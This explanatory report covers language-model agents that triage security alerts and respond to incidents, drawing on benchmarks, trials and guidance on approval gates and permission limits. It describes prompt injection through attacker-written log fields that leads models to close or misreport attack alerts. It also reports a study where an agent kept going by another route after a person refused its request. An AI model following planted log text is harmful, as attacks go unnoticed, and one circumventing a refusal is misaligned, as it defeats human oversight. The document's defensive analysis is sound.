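Much of the trouble came from searches that found nothing. One approach, which chose each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, but a search can also come back empty because it covered the wrong ten minutes or the wrong computer. Some attacks may leave few records and be harder to judge, so the empty searches may not account for the whole difference.

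Letting an agent review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Most of these 95 changes were made without any new records, so the agent was reinterpreting what it had already read. In the approach with checking questions, the review corrected 25 wrong answers and made 132 correct ones wrong.

The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. This is a serious weakness, because an analyst can correct a mistaken escalation, but it's possible that nobody will look at a dismissed alert again.

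Many of the misses were avoidable with the same logs and tools. If a company ran all five approaches and escalated an alert whenever any of them did, it would escalate 199 of the 225 attack alerts, reducing the miss rate to about 12%. It would also send analysts 143 false alarms.

### A stricter rule for dismissing alerts

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the investigation among three language models and an ordinary program. The first model, the Strategist, chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. The program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The second model, the Adversary, challenges the verdict without access to the Strategist's private reasoning. The third, the Judge, decides on the verdict or requests more evidence.

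AIDA needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. Only 12 of the roughly 230 alerts it sent were false alarms. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. It cost around 11 cents per alert.

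The improvement in catching attacks more likely came from how AIDA gathers and records evidence, and from its instructions, than from the debate between the models. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it correctly dismissed an alert that the Strategist had mistakenly escalated. On a smaller set with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist without the Adversary or the Judge found the same share of attacks as the full system. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may also have helped.

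The test also used a narrow mix of attack alerts. Of the 225 alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden pages or known weaknesses, which is noisy and often harmless in itself. The other five came from different activity, such as the attacker gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them. Five is too few for a reliable rate, but these may be the alerts a company would least want to close.

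AIDA found 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks. Its results varied widely between language models. On the 54-attack set, one open model with 9 billion parameters matched GPT-4.1, but another with 8 billion found only 9% of the attacks. A company that changes the model behind its triage system should therefore measure the miss rate again. Tsegai and colleagues recommend using AIDA to support analysts and having a person review high-impact decisions.

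### Learning from analysts' past decisions

In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) present AACT as a response to the volume of harmless alerts that analysts have to read, especially at companies that monitor many customers. According to *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025), AACT uses machine learning to copy analysts' triage decisions, automatically dismissing clearly benign alerts and moving critical ones up the queue.

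AACT has the advantage of having worked on live alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as deployed in a real security team. Wei and colleagues list it among systems with a reported low rate of missed attacks and a useful reduction in workload.

A low miss rate is easier to achieve if a system can leave difficult alerts to people. AACT closes only alerts that look clearly benign, whereas the agents in ALERT-BENCH had to decide every case. The rate also depends on who supplies the correct answers. If analysts wrongly closed a certain kind of alert in the past, a system that copies them will learn to do the same, and a test that treats their decisions as correct will count the mistake as a success. Wei and colleagues add that statistical systems of this kind can handle new patterns poorly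 and need a steady supply of well-kept records of past decisions.

Closing tickets without a person can make that supply worse over time. Once the software closes most benign-looking alerts, analysts no longer judge them independently. If the team retrains the system on all closed tickets, the system learns partly from its own decisions.

An agent can also miss few attacks by escalating more alerts. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an incident response agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks (2.9%), about the same share as AIDA. But it also treated 85 of 319 false alarms (27%) as real, compared with about 1% for AIDA. The agent was most likely to treat password-guessing alerts as real, catching 99.3% of the attacks but rejecting only 61.0% of the false alarms.

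According to SIR-Bench, experienced analysts under time pressure typically catch 85% to 90% of real attacks. This suggests an agent could miss fewer attacks than people do. However, the range comes from general operating data, not from analysts working on the same cases as the agent. Real attacks also made up 60% of the test, a far higher share than in an ordinary queue.

At a 3% miss rate, a company with 10 real attack alerts a day would wrongly close one about every three days. At the 40% rate of the best ordinary approach in ALERT-BENCH, it would wrongly close four a day. The damage depends on whether those attacks raise other alerts, because another open alert gives the team another chance to catch the attack.

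### Text that attackers write into logs

Attackers can also attempt prompt injection through security logs, because they write some of the logged text, such as the web address in a request or the username in a failed sign-in. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), such attempts manipulated GPT-4o mini, an older small model, in 26.6% of cases on average without defences, and in 11.8% with the strongest defence tested.

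Without defences, manipulation succeeded in 38% of the model's summaries, compared with 21% of its verdicts. A summary can leave out the attack without calling the alert benign, so an analyst who reads only the summary may not see a reason to look further. Both figures are averages over several kinds of manipulation, some of which never worked. The logs were synthetic and the model couldn't run its own searches, so the rates for a current agent could be quite different.

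Canale tested an automated attacker that could see each verdict and try again. Within eight attempts, it got the small Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks the model had originally kept open. Against the full design with the fixed policy, it erased none of the seven attacks it targeted. In two, it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert from the same attack stayed open. Seven attacks is a small sample, and a real attacker usually can't see the verdicts.

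### What a closure check should examine

An independent closure check is useful only if it uses evidence that the original verdict didn't. The reviews in ALERT-BENCH show the risk of asking an agent to reconsider the same material. The checker should therefore start from the original alert and the stored log entries, without seeing the first system's reasoning or summary.

Before an alert closes as benign, the checker should test the searches that led to that verdict. Suppose the first system found no records for the accountant's laptop around 10:02. The checker can search for something that ought to be there, such as her sign-in that morning. If that is missing too, the logs are incomplete or the search is wrong, and the empty result is not evidence that there was no attack.

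A harmless explanation needs its own evidence. If the ticket attributes the traffic to approved maintenance, the checker should find a change record that predates the alert and was written by someone other than the owner of the suspect account. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents access to change records, account roles and the purpose of each machine. The checker shouldn't accept an explanation that appears only in text the attacker could have written.

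A verdict usually concerns one alert, but an attack may produce several. The checker should look at every recent alert involving the same device, account or server, including those that have already closed. The explanations for three alerts may each be plausible alone but much less plausible together, especially if each is a different excuse for the same employee.

The checker can also use events from after the verdict. If the verdict came at 10:04, a check that evening could find that the accountant's laptop had since made new connections to the same server or an unusually large upload, or that an unfamiliar phone had been registered for sign-in. The attacker would still have had most of a day, so this works best as an addition to an immediate check.

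Canale suggests that software should not close an alert if its signals never appeared in the training history, but didn't test this rule. The rule could send analysts many harmless alerts after a company installs new software, though the model has little basis for judging them.

Before an incident closes as resolved, the checker should repeat the device lookup and search the whole company for connections to the attacker's server, which would catch a mix-up like the one with the recruiter's laptop. It should also look for unfinished tasks, such as the decision on reporting to regulators, which was still open when the ticket closed in the Saturday example.

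The team also has to find out whether the check works. Reading closed tickets at random finds wrongful closures slowly when they are rare. If the software closes 1,980 alerts a day and four of them are real attacks, reading 50 random tickets a day would find one about every ten days. The team could find them sooner by reading more tickets where searches returned nothing or the device is important, but that sample wouldn't directly give the overall miss rate.

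The team can get a quicker answer by running harmless imitations of attacks and counting how many of the resulting tickets close as benign. If the tickets from 60 independent test attacks all stay open, the team can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate for such attacks is below 5% (0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046). This applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and Canale's drop from 88% to 17% shows how badly a system can do on others.

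## Which steps should wait for a person, and what limits can stand in for one?

A step should wait for a person if a mistake would be hard to reverse or would disrupt many people, and if that person is likely to catch the mistake. Wiping a computer, isolating a server and reporting a breach all meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because analysts often accept wrong advice from software. For an ordinary office laptop, fixed limits on what the software can do are usually better than requiring a person's approval.

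### How often analysts catch a wrong verdict

The closest test on security staff is a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdict and a short explanation for every email. A third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing the agent existed.

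The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. Each queue included one phishing email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious, each with a plausible explanation for the wrong verdict.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, wrongly called harmless | Harmless | 46% | 17% |
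| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, rightly called harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Phishing, rightly called malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss the attack. Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference, and Bono concludes that analysts don't accept those without question. But if analysts had been asked to approve isolations based on those wrong "malicious" verdicts, they would still have approved more than half of them.

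The analysts had good reason to trust the "harmless" verdicts. Bono had told them that 95% were right, which was true of their queues. Of every 20 emails the agent called harmless, it classified 19 correctly, while the analysts who reviewed its verdicts classified roughly 17 correctly. The analysts found the planted phishing email 54% of the time, whereas closing all 20 unread would have missed it every time. For each one they found, they worked for about an hour, by the trial's timings, and raised five false alarms. Bono considers that a poor use of time, and Microsoft's product closes these emails without showing them to anyone. But an hour of work is worthwhile if the email would have led to ransomware.

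Bono's result is stronger than we would expect from research in other fields. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on a machine's advice and four in which they didn't. Overreliance was much weaker when experts worked in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for example, wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments of tissue samples. Time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent.

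Training may help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong advice on an easy identification task, after adjustment for age, sex and experience with AI. The cadets may also have differed from the public in ways the study didn't measure.

Better explanations are a less reliable remedy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that did not use security staff, gave people advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. With the most detailed explanations, the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Their overall results still improved because they also accepted more of the correct advice. They had become more willing to agree, but no better at telling good advice from bad. That helps if the aim is a higher average score, but an approval gate is meant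 to catch the occasional wrong recommendation.

### Approval by habit

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. One manager said that a team gets used to good results until "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the model's output.

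*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of AI agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval gave the user too little information to judge it, such as a short command that ran a script without showing its contents. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often review prevented harm.

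A long run of approvals doesn't prove that the reviewer trusts the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that repeated approval could reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A refusal therefore has to remove the agent's ability to carry out the action by any route.

The evidence on lost skills is weaker. One analyst in the study by Thurner and colleagues predicted that people would forget how to investigate, much as they have forgotten how to read paper maps, but the study didn't measure anyone's skills. Still, some participants said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If software takes over the routine cases on which junior analysts learn, a company may eventually have fewer people who can review it. Having analysts handle some cases without the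 model would keep them in practice and provide independent verdicts to compare with the software's.

### What an approval gate costs

Waiting for approval has two costs. The attack continues while the request is pending, and the reviewer sometimes refuses an isolation that was right. Using the earlier symbols, p is the probability that the device is compromised, C is the cost of isolating an innocent device, and D is the loss that immediate isolation avoids. Compared with isolating at once, the gate pays for itself when:

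```
(1 − p) × c × C  >  p × (m × D + (1 − m) × L) + r
```

Here c is the share of wrong isolations that the reviewer stops, m is the share of correct ones that the reviewer refuses, L is the loss while a correct one waits for review, and r is the cost of the review.

Rough values are available from Bono's analysts, who stopped 46% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts and rejected 12% of the right ones. Suppose p is 31%, as in the earlier example, and the device is a laptop for which C is $200 and D is $20,000. The gate then saves about $63 per request by preventing wrong isolations but loses about $744 by refusing correct ones, before counting any delay or the analyst's time.

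For the hospital server, where C is $900,000 and D is $100,000, the same reviewer would save about $286,000 per request and cost at most $31,000 plus the cost of the review. But the reviewer would approve 54% of the wrong isolations, at an expected cost of more than $330,000, while leaving the server connected would cost $31,000 on average. The system should therefore never ask the reviewer to approve isolating the server on evidence this weak. The gate is useful only in addition to the isolation threshold.

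These rates come from phishing emails that analysts judged in two or three minutes each. Someone who phones the hospital ward before deciding may do far better.

Staff time also limits how many steps can wait for a person's approval. SANS Institute reports that two-thirds of security teams in its 2025 survey couldn't keep pace with their alerts. Each approval request adds to the same queue, and an analyst who approves laptop isolations all morning has less attention left for a request to isolate a server.

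### The arguments for and against removing the gate

Supporters of full autonomy mainly cite speed. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) writes that it is "time to take AI off the leash" so that defenders can detect and repair attacks "at machine speed". Some practitioners in Thurner's study felt they had little choice because attackers and competitors were adopting the same technology.

Requiring approval can also be unfair to the analyst. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports that half of organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable when an AI error causes a security failure. An analyst who approves dozens of requests at a glance may be blamed for decisions the software has in effect already made. Removing this kind of approval step would at least make it clear that the company chose to automate the action.

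People who want to keep human approval point out that security teams make their mistakes on a live network. "In a SOC, there's no safe environment to see what happens," one security chief told Thurner and colleagues. Another said that customers hit by ransomware "won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability." Most participants wanted software that assists analysts, and most also wanted it to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. More false alarms would undermine that check, because they mean more approval requests and more careless approvals.

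Sophos, which monitors more than 60,000 customers, already closes more than half of its cases without a person, according to a PCQuest interview with Aaron Bugal, an executive at the company. Unfamiliar or uncertain cases may go to senior analysts. Sophos may also restrict a suspicious process or block new sessions before the investigation ends, because a reversible precaution can be better than waiting. The article doesn't give an error rate for the cases closed without a person.

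SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* suggests deciding what to automate by how hard a wrong action is to undo, and giving reversible, high-volume work to the machine. That is a good test for isolation, but the article also assigns alert triage to the machine, and a wrongly closed alert is reversible only if someone discovers the mistake. The article cites Bono's trial as evidence that the gains come from redirecting human attention instead of removing people, but 83% of the productivity gain in that trial came from not showing analysts the emails that the agent had called harmless. Canale's comparison, in which automatic response contained about half as many attacks as human review, is a reason to be especially careful about closing alerts automatically.

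Approval is most valuable when the approver knows something the software can't look up. The engineer responsible for a payroll server knows that salaries go out tonight and that the backup failed last week. A security analyst with the same logs as the software has much less to add.

### Making an approval meaningful

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in current agent products show a single line containing the command. A reviewer wouldn't learn from "Contain device SRV-0417" that 600 people will lose access to patient records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that a request restate what the user wanted, describe the consequence, and tie the approval to the exact action. If the target or the duration changes afterwards, the approval should lapse.

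Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. A form that accepts one click for "yes" but requires a written reason for "no" probably has the same effect.

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse, then adding deliberately wrong requests that the system blocks before they take effect. If two in three proposed isolations are wrong and an analyst refuses only one in a hundred, the approval step isn't working. According to the same document, an agent whose approvals are only a formality should count as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

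The company also has to decide what the software should do if nobody answers. It could isolate a laptop after two minutes. For a server, it could call the next person on the list and meanwhile block only the connection to the attacker's address.

### Limits on what the software can touch

The first limit should be the permissions of the account that the playbook or agent uses. If that account can isolate laptops but can't change passwords or delete logs, a mistaken or manipulated agent can't do those things. This is safer than an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the agent can misread or ignore an instruction. Even with narrow permissions, the agent can still isolate the wrong laptop, because the account needs permission to isolate laptops.

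A list of permitted actions can set finer limits than permissions often can. The endpoint software may have a single permission for all response commands, including isolating a device and wiping it. A program between the agent and the endpoint software can check each command against the list, allowing isolation but rejecting a wipe. It can also reject a network range where the playbook should name a single device, which would stop a formatting error from applying a command to 256 addresses instead of one. The list won't stop a permitted action taken for a bad reason.

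Devices that a playbook should not isolate on its own need a separate list. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a sample set of rules for agents and playbooks, forbids automatic isolation of essential servers such as domain controllers, which handle sign-ins for a whole company. It requires an analyst's approval for other production or high-value machines. Before isolating a device, the playbook must check that the endpoint software is responding. Afterwards, it must try to connect to the device from a test machine. If the connection still works, the case goes to an analyst.

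A list of servers exempt from automatic isolation protects only those someone remembered to include, so it won't protect a laptop that has become the only machine able to print a warehouse's shipping labels. An attacker on an exempt server also escapes automatic isolation, so an alert there should page someone immediately.

A written limit can also easily be ambiguous. In the sample rules, isolation requires a high-confidence alert and a file that more than ten sources flag as malicious, "AND/OR" contact with a suspicious address. Two programmers could implement that differently, and one version would isolate many more devices than the other.

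### Limits on scale and time

A cap on isolations per hour limits the damage from a faulty detection rule. The company in the earlier example isolates about 29 devices a day. If these isolations were independent and all fell within eight working hours, normal isolations would exceed a cap of ten an hour on only about one working day in a hundred. If a bad rule then flagged 1,900 laptops at once, only ten would go offline in the first hour.

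The cap would be harmful if the 1,900 alerts were real. If ransomware spread to 200 laptops in an hour, the cap would leave 190 of them connected, so reaching the cap should page a person who can raise it. An attacker could also use up the cap by provoking ten false isolations before the real attack. Counting laptops and servers separately makes this harder, as does reserving part of the cap for alerts with the strongest evidence. The cap should cover all playbooks together, because five playbooks that each had a cap of ten could isolate fifty devices.

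If isolation expires unless someone renews it, a device won't stay offline just because everyone forgot about it. But the expiry can also reconnect an infected laptop, so the playbook should warn an analyst before the time runs out. Renewal should require new evidence or a person's decision, because software that repeats the same wrong lookup would keep the device isolated by mistake.

Rollback returns the device to its previous state, so the playbook has to record that state before it acts. Suppose the company had already disabled a departing employee's account, and the playbook disabled it again during an incident. A rollback that simply enables the account would restore his access. Rollback can't recover the accountant's missed payment run or evidence that a restart has erased.

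A stop control halts every unattended action at once. Staff can use it before they understand what is wrong with a rule, but only once they have noticed a problem. It has to cancel commands that are still waiting for sleeping laptops, or those laptops will go offline when someone opens them the next morning. It should work by withdrawing the agent's credentials, and the agent shouldn't be able to restore them. Staff also need a way to reach the control without their usual computers, which may be among the isolated devices.

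Before letting the software act, the team can test it on real alerts. It records what it would have done but sends no commands. If analysts check 100 of these decisions and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. The test would quickly expose the mistake in "find_device" that isolated the recruiter's laptop, as long as the analysts looked up the device themselves. It can't show which services fail when a server is actually disconnected, or catch a faulty rule that is added later.

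### A fixed check between the model and the network

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, built and tested a system that applies several of these limits to a language model. Each agent consists of three files. One is a manifest, which lists the actions the agent may request and the form its report must take. The others contain its instructions and facts about the network, such as which services normally exchange data. The system works as follows:

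1. A sensor raises an alert, and an ordinary program chooses the agent for that kind of alert.
2. The model searches a read-only store of logs. The program limits the number of searches and the number of results.
3. The model submits a structured report that names the target and states whether it confirms an attack.
4. The program checks that the report contains the required fields in the right format, and that the requested action is in the manifest.
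5. If the report passes and confirms an attack, the program blocks the network connection.

The model never controls the network directly. If text planted in a log misleads it, it can only request an action that the manifest allows. But Barbieri and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

The system ran on Perry, a test platform with emulated computers, against a simulated attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware. One agent looked for connections to the attacker's control server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. Each agent ran three times with each of three language models, for 18 trials.

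| Model | Contained the attack | Failed on report format | Declined to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 6 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 13 of 18 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 contained attacks, one computer was infected and the attacker took no files. In the other five, the attack spread to seven computers and the attacker took four files. The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt to the model, not counting the time the sensor took to notice the attack.

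Strict checking prevents mistaken blocks by rejecting invalid requests, but the four format failures show that it doesn't make the network safe. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight correctly formatted reports during its investigation but included none in its final answer. The program rejected the answer, and the attack ran to completion. Accepting an earlier report would have been risky, because the model might have reached a different conclusion by the end. A better fallback would be to ask once more for the report and then page an analyst.

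Another 18 planned runs never reached the agent because the companies hosting the models rejected the requests. In two cases the model's name no longer worked. Leaving these runs out is reasonable when comparing models, but if a company's playbook requests were rejected in the same way during an attack, the agent would not respond.

The biggest gap is that every trial contained an attack, so the results don't show how often PocketAgents would block something harmless. An agent that confirmed every alert could have scored 18 out of 18, as long as it named the attacker's server each time. Barbieri and colleagues name trials with ordinary traffic as the next experiment. They also didn't test the same models without the format check, so the trials don't show that the check improves the decisions.

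The design also calls for a check that the target appears in the logs the model searched, but Barbieri and colleagues applied it only after the trials, to the recorded results. In all 13 blocks the target was the attacker's server. If it ran live, the check would stop a block on an address the model had invented. It wouldn't have protected the recruiter's laptop, because a mistaken lookup returns a real device that appears in the logs.

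One trial shows the value of a narrow action. A web server was exchanging data with a single outside address on two ports, one for legitimate monitoring and one for the attacker's control channel. The agent blocked only the port used by the attacker. Blocking the whole address would also have cut off the monitoring.

PocketAgents doesn't yet have blocks that expire, exceptions for particular kinds of device, or approval by several people for shared equipment. It would need at least the first two before it could safely run unattended on a company's network.

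### Routing by business impact

A different design decides which actions need a person by estimating how much each would disrupt the business. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, score every possible action by how well it contains the attack and how much it interrupts:

```
score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact
```

In their example, an attacker has stolen a finance analyst's password and is moving from her workstation towards a database server. The system recommends isolating the workstation, which scores 0.599 (0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15), over disabling her account (0.498) or monitoring alone (0.105). Responses with a high projected impact go to an analyst, and the rest can run automatically.

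The routing is sensible, but the score alone wouldn't protect an important server. Even with the maximum impact of 1, isolating one at the same containment value of 0.92 would score 0.344, still far above monitoring. That protection depends on the separate rule that sends high-impact actions to an analyst. The score also leaves out the probability that the device is compromised, so it would rank the actions in the same order whether that probability was 20% or 90%.

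AgentSOC does consider harmless explanations earlier in the process. In the example, it rejected misconfiguration as the cause because its map of the company showed no service or scheduled task belonging to the user. If the map were out of date, it could reject a true explanation.

Roy and Singh tested the design on a sample of 5,000 recorded events and an invented network of 50 devices. They used simple estimates for business impact, and the system sent no real commands. The whole process took about half a second, so estimating the impact needn't delay isolating a device. The test doesn't show whether the estimates would be right.

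In *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026) also propose accounting for disagreement between agents. If one agent attributes a strange login to travel and another to a stolen password, their system can gather more evidence or escalate the case instead of acting. They tested this on standard research datasets, so its effect on isolating real devices is unknown.

### Which actions should wait

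| Action | Can the team reverse it? | Blast radius | Suggested human role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather context | Yes, unless data leaves the company | Almost none | None for searches; approve uploads of internal files | Searches change nothing, but an outside scanning service may keep a confidential file |
| Isolate a laptop | Usually within minutes | One employee | Review soon afterwards and release if wrong | A delay or a wrong refusal usually costs more than a wrong isolation |
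| Isolate a server | The connection, but not the interrupted work | Everyone who depends on the service | Approve first, with the service's owner | The owner may know about consequences that no log shows |
| Patch | Usually; a wipe is permanent without a copy | One device, or thousands | None for a tested patch on one laptop; approve wipes, server repairs and wider rollouts | A faulty patch can disable many machines, and a wipe destroys evidence |
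| Notify | No | From one employee to the public | None for fixed messages to staff; approve reports to regulators and customers | External reports need legal judgement, and the company can't withdraw them |
| Close the ticket | On paper, but not the damage done meanwhile | Potentially the whole company | Close confirmed incidents; check samples of alerts closed as benign | A wrongful closure rarely draws attention to itself |

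The unattended entries assume the limits above are in place. Without a cap, for example, software could isolate every laptop instead of just one. The entry for closure is the most debatable. A company that can't read most of its alerts will have to let software close some of them, and the safest to close are familiar, low-risk alerts with positive evidence of a harmless cause.

The main official guidance is NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for human approval of any action "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. TechInformed reports that the agencies also want approval for actions that are difficult to reverse, and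 want requests to delete logs held until a person has reviewed them.

The table is mostly consistent with this. Wiping a laptop is a system reset, so it should wait for a person even though a playbook can do it easily. Sending data out of the network could include uploading a suspicious file to an outside scanner, which many playbooks do without approval. The rule on deleting logs matters during repair, when an agent cleaning up after an attacker might delete the only record of the attack.

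Whether isolating a laptop should wait for a person may depend on who uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and deploy them incrementally. In separate advice on AI in cyber defence, it recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Disconnecting one office laptop probably falls below that level, but disconnecting a surgeon's or a control-room operator's may not.

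The table is stricter about closing tickets than a test based on reversibility would be. Under that test, a company could easily class closure as low-risk, because reopening a ticket takes one click, and let an agent do it from the first day. The joint guidance focuses on agents built on language models, but a fixed script that isolates a server can do just as much harm and deserves the same limits.

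Following the agencies' advice to start small, a company could begin by automating the gathering of context, then rehearse laptop isolation for a few weeks before turning it on with a low cap. Bugal suggests reviewing completed cases closely for the first 90 to 180 days. The company should restart this period after a major change to the model, the detection rules or the list of permitted actions, because the earlier results may no longer apply.
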